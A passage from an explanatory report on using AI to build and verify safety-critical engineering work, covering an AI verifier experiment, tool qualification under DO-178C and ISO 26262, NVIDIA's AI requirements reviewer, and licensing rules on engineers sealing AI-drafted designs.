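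One of the faults involved a label on each payment request that stops a retry from charging the customer twice. The label should be tied to the user, but in the faulty version it was tied to the login session, so a retry after logging in again could charge the customer twice. The builder had written this part correctly but never tested it. The builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten trials, while the verifier caught them in six of the ten.

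The verifier from another provider did no better than the builder's own tests. The verifier that used the same model as the builder caught 13 faults that the other verifier missed, and the reverse never happened. This seems to contradict the worry about shared training.

The experiment didn't test for common-cause error, in which the checker makes the same mistake as the builder, because every program the builder wrote was correct. The faults came from Sion and April or from models other than the builder, so the experiment measured only how thoroughly each verifier tested. If Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, had misread a requirement, a fresh copy might have misread it in the same way every time, and these results would look no different.

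The comparison between providers also involved only one pair of models. Sion and April note that it can't separate the effect of the provider from the effect of ability. GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the same-model verifier, so it may have done less work. A stronger or more persistent model from another company could reverse the result.

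The study does support a precaution that takes little effort, which is to have the checking done by an AI that has not seen the draft's history and that writes its tests from the specification before opening the program. The same order seemed sensible for people reviewing hazard analyses. Most of the detection came from tests written before the verifier saw the program. The same-model verifiers that began with the specification also reported unclear points in it, such as whether an empty payment label is valid. Neither the builder nor the verifier that saw the program from the start raised these points. But no AI in any condition raised the question of whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which is the kind of question a person who has run such a service would ask.

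### A fault in the test equipment

After the runs, Sion and April found a mistake in their harness, the software that ran the tests. Programmers often write one test and run it with several different inputs. The harness failed to supply those inputs, so every test of this type failed on every program, including the reference. These tests made up 282 of the 323 that they had counted as invalid.

The defect hardly affected the detection figures, which excluded invalid tests. With those tests working, detection was 96% for the same-model verifier, 87% for GPT-5.5 and still 85% for the builder.

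Under the study's rule, one failed test was enough to block a program's release. The same-model verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and still did so in eight with the harness repaired. At a false-oracle rate of 0.7%, a set of 100 such tests has about an even chance of containing at least one false oracle. Most of the false oracles required something that the specification had left open.

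None of this made any program worse. In one run, the builder received the test failures, correctly replied that the tests were being called without their inputs, and left its program unchanged. Requiring it to fix every failure might have made the program worse, so a person needs to see which failures the builder disputes and why.

No faulty program reached the release stage, so the study couldn't measure how often an AI gate would stop one. It measured only the harm from false alarms.

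Sion and April leave two judgements to people. Before any programming, a person approves a list of what the tests must demonstrate, and so decides that the specification matches what the users need. Before release, a person accepts the risks that the tests did not cover, which means judging the surroundings in which the program will run. These judgements concern what Jackson calls the requirement and the environment, both of which were wrong for the beam with the hoist. The experiment gave the verifiers the specification directly, so it did not test how well people make either judgement.

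### What tool qualification asks

The faulty harness is a small example of why safety standards have rules for tools as well as people. Tool qualification is formal evidence that a project can rely on a software tool for a stated use. If a firm wants to count an AI's verdict as a check, rather than as advice to a human checker, it has to address these rules.

In aviation, DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Its companion, DO-330, sets out the evidence required at each of five levels. For the most critical software, a tool that writes code needs the highest level because it can introduce an error into the aircraft's software. At worst, a tool that only checks will miss an error, so it needs the lowest level, or the next one up if the project also uses its results to justify dropping other checks.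 Even at the lowest level, the project has to state what the tool must do and show by testing that it does so in the environment where the project uses it.

ISO 26262 sets a tool confidence level (TCL) for each use of a tool. The level depends on whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and on how likely it is that something else would prevent or detect the malfunction.

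| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence that something else would prevent or detect it | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 | Required, with stricter methods for the highest integrity levels |

A firm can qualify a tool by pointing to its record in earlier use, assessing how its supplier developed it, testing it against its requirements, or showing that the supplier followed a safety standard. These methods work well for a program that measures holes in a bracket, because its task is exact, it always gives the same result for the same file, and the firm uses the same version that passed the tests.

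A language model fits nearly all of these criteria badly. A prompt such as "Find what is wrong with this requirement" has no exact expected result to test against. The record of earlier use belongs to an earlier model, and suppliers release new ones every few months. The prompt, settings and reference documents all affect the output, so changing any of them changes the tool. The supplier is unlikely to have trained the model under a safety standard.

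The most common complaint about AI checkers is that their output is random, and this may be the easiest problem to fix. A firm can run a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers with settings that make the output repeatable. Repeatability makes errors easier to study, but it doesn't make them rarer, and a requirement that the model wrongly passes today will pass again tomorrow.

The remaining option is to test the AI on a large sample. By the arithmetic for Tan's statistical gates, an AI must catch all 299 errors in a test to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of errors, and it must be tested again whenever the model changes. This is feasible for a narrow, frequent task, such as finding requirements without units, but hardly feasible for finding missing hazards, because nobody can list them all.

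Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, asks the industry the open question of whether a project can qualify an AI tool so that its results count towards certification with no person involved. He points out that AI results are always approximations. After its June 2026 workshop in London, ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, called the debate over how far to trust such tools "very live".

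Ladkin described the forthcoming standard ISO/IEC 22440 as guidance on neural networks inside critical systems, but according to BSI, the British standards body, it also covers AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) singles out Annex C of the draft, on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The series was still unfinished in spring 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, the examples of application, on 11 April. An agreed method would save each firm from inventing its own and persuading its assessor to accept it, but it wouldn't provide the missing measurements of how many errors a given model overlooks.

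### NVIDIA's AI reviewer

One developer has published a plan for getting an AI reviewer accepted under the current rules. Di Miscio and Saracino describe a tool that checks whether the software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for cars, are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down from higher-level requirements. Ordinary software fetches the requirements and stores the results, while language models do most of the analysis. The tool reports findings but can't edit requirements, and an engineer decides what to do about each finding.

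They have tuned it to raise too many findings rather than too few, reasoning that an unnecessary finding does less harm than a missed one. That is reasonable up to a point, but a reviewer tired of trivial findings may dismiss the important ones too.

Under ISO 26262, they accept that the tool could miss an error and so affect safety. They claim high confidence that other measures would catch its mistakes, including the tool's design, rules about how engineers use it, and later checks in the project. That gives an expected tool confidence level of TCL1, so the tool would need no qualification. In return, they say it "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate. The evidence would be human review supported by the tool.

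This account comes from the developer's own slides, which give no figures for how many errors the tool finds or misses. The developer calls the classification "expected", but an outside assessor may classify the tool differently.

The plan is cautious, and letting AI criticise before it may write seems the right order. But the argument is inconsistent: it says the tool needs no qualification because people will catch what it misses, yet it justifies the tool on the grounds that people can't review everything. If engineers still review every requirement as thoroughly as before, the classification is sound but the tool saves no review time. If they come to rely on it, they save time, but the high confidence is no longer justified. Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency after missed errors among their risks. Developers tested by Tufano and colleagues added little to a review that an AI had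 started, which suggests that this risk is serious.

In the next stage of the plan, once the AI reviewer has proved dependable, NVIDIA intends to let other AI tools write artefacts and have AI reviewers check them, with people overseeing both. If the same model or closely related models write and review the artefacts, the most important number is the correlation between the writer's and the reviewer's mistakes, and the slides give no estimate of it.

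A firm in this position could test the claim of high confidence directly by giving a random sample of the requirements that the AI reviewer had passed to engineers who had not seen its findings. If they found no errors in a sample of 299, the firm could claim that fewer than 1% of the passed requirements contain an error its engineers can see. The engineers would therefore need to know the vehicle well.

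## Who may sign for AI-generated engineering work

Licensing laws set rules for the person who takes responsibility for a design, in addition to the rules that safety standards set for the checker. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer usually has to seal the drawings for a bridge or a public building before construction. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Chapter 89C*, the state's licensing law, the right to practise engineering is personal, depends on the individual's qualifications and cannot be transferred. So a person has to sign, however much of the design came from an AI.

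### What the seal asserts

The stated purpose of a seal in the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 137.33* is to assure users that the named engineer performed the work or directly supervised it. The seal is therefore an assurance about the history of the drawings rather than their correctness, and nobody can confirm that history by looking at the drawings.

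Engineers call this relationship to the work responsible charge. A model law from NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines it as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), requires the engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. Under the statement, reviewing documents after someone has prepared them, without involvement in their design and development, does not count as responsible charge.

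A specialist could spend a week recalculating every member of a finished design, find nothing wrong, and still not be in responsible charge of it. The specialist would have verified the design, but sealing it would also mean claiming responsible charge.

North Carolina has a binding rule on the subject, which the licensing board's lawyer explains in Tripp (2024), *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*. Since May 2024, an engineer who seals a document must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and must:

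- have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and when finished, and give direction throughout its development
- be personally aware of its scope, needs, limitations and special requirements
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show proficiency
- accept full responsibility

The engineer also has to keep the calculations, drawings and other records to prove all this. Tripp adds a ten-question test from an earlier newsletter. The questions include whether the engineer set the criteria, was involved from start to finish, and spent enough time during the work to understand the details.

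Other states word the rule differently. The definition in the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* includes establishing the method of work, reviewing designs, correcting errors, setting quality controls and communicating with clients. The engineer has to do substantially all of these, so review alone would probably not be enough there either.

### A competent engineer who skimmed the plans

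NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the idea to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. A client hired "Engineer A", a licensed environmental engineer, to write a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site that A had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. A had strong technical expertise but was less confident in writing, and the supervisor who had reviewed A's draft reports, Engineer B, had just retired.

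A used AI software to draft the report and an AI drafting tool to prepare the plans. The drafting tool was new to the market and to A. A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. A did not mention the AI in either document.

The client found the report satisfactory apart from minor edits, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required.

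The board reached three conclusions:

- **The report was partly ethical.** A was competent and had verified the content. But A had put the client's private information into the AI software without permission, and had not included the required technical citations.
- **The use of AI for the plans was not unethical in itself.** A's failure to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans was.
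- **A had no duty to tell the client about the AI,** unless the contract required it. Engineers should still consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The board based its view of design software on two older cases. In Case 90-6, it found that engineers could ethically seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design, whether they prepared the documents themselves or directed others who did, but it worried that engineers might rely on such systems too much or use them as a substitute for judgement. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as making it possible to design any construction project by pointing and clicking, even for someone who had never designed a highway. The engineer then began offering to design facilities without any experience of such work, which the board found unethical.

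Unlike the engineer in Case 98-3, Engineer A had the knowledge to judge what the software produced but did not use it. A was licensed, had years of experience and knew the site, so A would have passed any test of qualifications. The check failed because A did not do it properly. A needed to compare the plans with the regulations to find the missing safety features.

The board notes that A was working without B's help, which may be part of the explanation. But the facts mention B's reviews only in connection with reports, and A handled the report well. Perhaps A checked the writing closely because it was a known weakness, and gave the plans only a quick look because design was a strength. If so, a firm should worry about its experts' reviews in the areas where they feel most confident.

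The opinion appears inconsistent on disclosure. In its discussion, the board cites a third case, 83-3, on acknowledging significant contributions by others, and writes that AI "fundamentally shaped the report and design documents, warranting disclosure" under the code's rule on giving credit. Yet it concludes that there was no obligation to disclose. Credit also seems a weak reason for disclosure, since software doesn't benefit from it. A better reason is that the next person to check the plans would know to look for omissions.

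### Whether anyone can be in responsible charge of a design made in minutes

Suppose an engineer asks an AI to design the steel frame of a small warehouse, receives the calculations, drawings and specification ten minutes later, and then spends two days checking them. May this engineer seal the drawings?

On a strict reading of NSPE's statement, an engineer who saw only the finished documents may not sign for them, because later review, however thorough, doesn't count as involvement in the design. This restriction makes sense. An engineer who was absent when the column spacing was chosen, for example, doesn't know which alternatives were rejected or why, and can't rely on the AI model's explanation.

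But the strict reading would also exclude tools that engineers have used for years. Clayton (2026) notes in *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering* that structural software has calculated the size and spacing of ordinary members for decades. Nobody supervises each step. An engineer could also satisfy the letter of the rule by splitting one prompt into 20 and approving each answer without much thought.

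The more permissive reading treats the AI like a junior engineer under supervision, a comparison NSPE's board also makes. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the result, and accepts it only after understanding it. The board asks engineers to do the same with AI. On this view, how long the draft took to produce hardly matters.

A junior engineer gives a supervisor information that an AI may not. Under the North Carolina test, it matters whether the engineer trained the people doing the work and knows their capabilities and methods. After two years with a graduate, a supervisor may know that the graduate is careful with units and weak on connections. A supplier can replace an AI model within months, and the new model may have different weaknesses. A graduate would also come back several times during those two weeks with questions, such as whether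 the warehouse will have a crane, and the supervisor would learn about an assumption from each one. A model can ask questions too, but one told to produce a complete design may settle such points without asking.

It would be sensible to judge whether an engineer may sign by the decisions they made instead of the hours they spent. The engineer could set the loads, the structural system and the way the building resists wind before the AI draws anything. The AI would then propose a framing plan, which the engineer would change or approve before the AI sized the members. An engineer who works this way has made the main decisions and can answer questions about them. An engineer who typed one sentence and reviewed the result has not made those decisions, even after two days of careful checking. Working in stages loses some of the AI's speed but keeps much of it.

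A specialist who first sees a completed design would have to reopen the decisions behind it and treat it as a suggestion, which would make the specialist its author instead of its independent reviewer.

### What other bodies ask of the signer

Most guidance agrees that the engineer stays responsible and that AI is a tool. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The guidance differs more on what the engineer must be able to do.

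North Carolina has the strictest requirement. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), issued by the state's licensing board (NCBELS), requires the engineer to be capable of reproducing the output without any AI program. This seems reasonable for the warehouse frame, which a structural engineer could design with ordinary software. The requirement is harder to apply when an AI has compared 10,000 layouts and picked one, because the engineer could show that the chosen layout works but could hardly repeat the search.

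The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors sees no need for new rules. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) tells engineers to review AI outputs for completeness and accuracy, as with any software, and not to use AI on projects in which they lack established competence. NCEES also forbids using AI to practise outside one's competence, in a 2025 position statement reproduced in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Idaho's board recommends the statement to its engineers but has not adopted it as law or rule.

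A well-made automatic check might let an engineer from another field produce a sound floor beam, but these limits on competence would still bar that engineer from sealing it. The specialist who wrote the check's rules could not seal it either without becoming personally aware of what this particular building needs. Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, warns in IIBEC's *Mishandling AI Tools Puts Engineers at Risk for Ethics Violations* (2025) that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to exceed their technical competence.

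*Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026) explains that in North Carolina, several professionals can certify the same document if each notes under the seal which subject they are responsible for. If a mechanical engineer used AI both to size a pressure vessel's relief valve and to write its trip logic, the engineer could therefore seal only the sizing, and a control engineer who had directed the work on the logic could seal that part. In NCBELS's *NC Bulletin Fall 2025* (2025), the board's chair at the time suggested that engineers in responsible charge work with people who know AI software to develop ways of reviewing its output.

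Canadian regulators have dealt more directly with supervision. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has also adopted as a guideline, requires an engineer who takes responsibility for a subordinate's use of AI to be actively involved in the subordinate's work and to apply the same care as if they had used the AI themselves. Clayton gives students a scenario in which a senior engineer suspects that a junior used AI for a design whose member sizes look reasonable. Under the British Columbia advice, the senior engineer would have to find out what the AI did, even though the sizes look reasonable. If the risk assessment rates the work as high-risk, a separate professional must also review it independently.

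Under the same advisory, engineers should not rely on AI outputs in projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the underlying processes and reasoning behind them. This could exclude much current use, because nobody fully understands how a large language model reaches an answer. The requirement is workable if it refers to the engineering reasoning, which an engineer can reconstruct and check, but the wording is unclear on this point.

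APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, tells engineers to treat AI results no differently from those of software, calculators or lookup tables. That comparison is too favourable to language models, which, unlike lookup tables, can choose which load case to consider. By contrast, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from Newfoundland and Labrador, accepts that engineers may be unable to verify the inner logic of most tools based on language models, and asks for more human review and independent verification to compensate.

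In *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written for the federation Engineers Europe, Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026) state that engineers are personally responsible for signing off work and cannot delegate this responsibility to tools. They recommend a basic review when AI is used for tasks such as formatting. Where AI influences design decisions or safety-critical elements, they want formal verification and validation, traceable assumptions and an independent review.

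The table compares the guidance on two practical questions.

| Body | What must the engineer know or be able to do? | Must the engineer tell the client about the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Be competent in the field and understand the output | Only if the contract requires it, but should consider it |
| NCBELS | Reproduce the output without AI | Not addressed |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Have established competence in the project's subject | Not addressed |
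| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | Consider whether they could get the same result by conventional methods | No explicit duty, but should consider sharing the risks |
| APEGA | Understand the tool's risks and limits and the validity of its results | Should advise clients about emerging technologies in general |
| PEGNL | Verify the output independently, by traditional methods or professional judgement | Yes, where AI materially influences a deliverable |
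| Cortis and colleagues | Understand the work well enough to justify it | Should document the use; no stated duty to tell the client |

UK engineering bodies rely more on principles. In their joint *Statement of ethical principles for the engineering profession* (2026), the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Engineering Council ask engineers to work only within their current competence or under competent supervision, and to consider fully the risks of technologies such as AI. They describe these as principles, not rules. Surveyors have stricter obligations. Building Engineer's *Practical AI* reports that a standard from their professional body, RICS, made some requirements for AI use mandatory from March 2026.

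### Complaints and negligence claims

The guidance from Texas, North Carolina, Alberta and British Columbia is based on existing duties and cites no disciplinary decision about AI-drafted work. Such cases may exist, but they would be hard to find in the published totals. Evans breaks down the 164 cases that North Carolina's board handled in the 2025 financial year by type of licensee and source of complaint, but not by whether AI was involved.

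Clayton writes that boards regularly cite engineers for violations due partly to inadequate technical knowledge of their design software. The same charge would apply to an engineer who sealed an AI's output without understanding it. APEGA says it will review complaints about AI like any others. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the committee that considers complaints will look for evidence of how the engineer verified the output, how a professional oversaw it and whether the report disclosed the AI's role. Engineers there cannot use the software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

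These are professional penalties, and PEGNL leaves legal liability to the courts. In the UK, the law firm HCR Law warns in *AI and professional negligence* that professionals who rely on wrong AI output may face a negligence claim, because they remain responsible for work that reaches the client.

AI can also help people who have no right to sign. Evans reports that fraudulent seals are increasing nationally, often on work bought through freelance websites and sometimes with real engineers' licence numbers. Evans adds that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. A client who receives polished, sealed plans may therefore need to confirm with the named engineer that the seal is genuine.

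### Where no licence is required

Many engineers never seal any work, and many states exempt those who design products for the manufacturer that employs them from licensing. The person who approves an AI-drafted hazard analysis for a car or an infusion pump may therefore need no licence. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* objects to state laws that exempt certain people and organisations, because many engineers' work directly affects public safety. NSPE wants to end these exemptions.

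Other controls apply to such products. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews infusion pumps before they go on sale. American car makers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards. Many firms also follow standards such as ISO 26262, which provides for an independent assessor, and injured customers can sue. These controls apply mainly to the company and its product, and do less to identify one engineer who made the decisions and could lose a licence over them.

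A manufacturer could adopt part of responsible charge without a change in the law. It could name one engineer for each AI-drafted artefact, involve that engineer before anyone prompts the AI, and release the work only after the engineer has answered a colleague's questions about the main decisions without consulting the AI.
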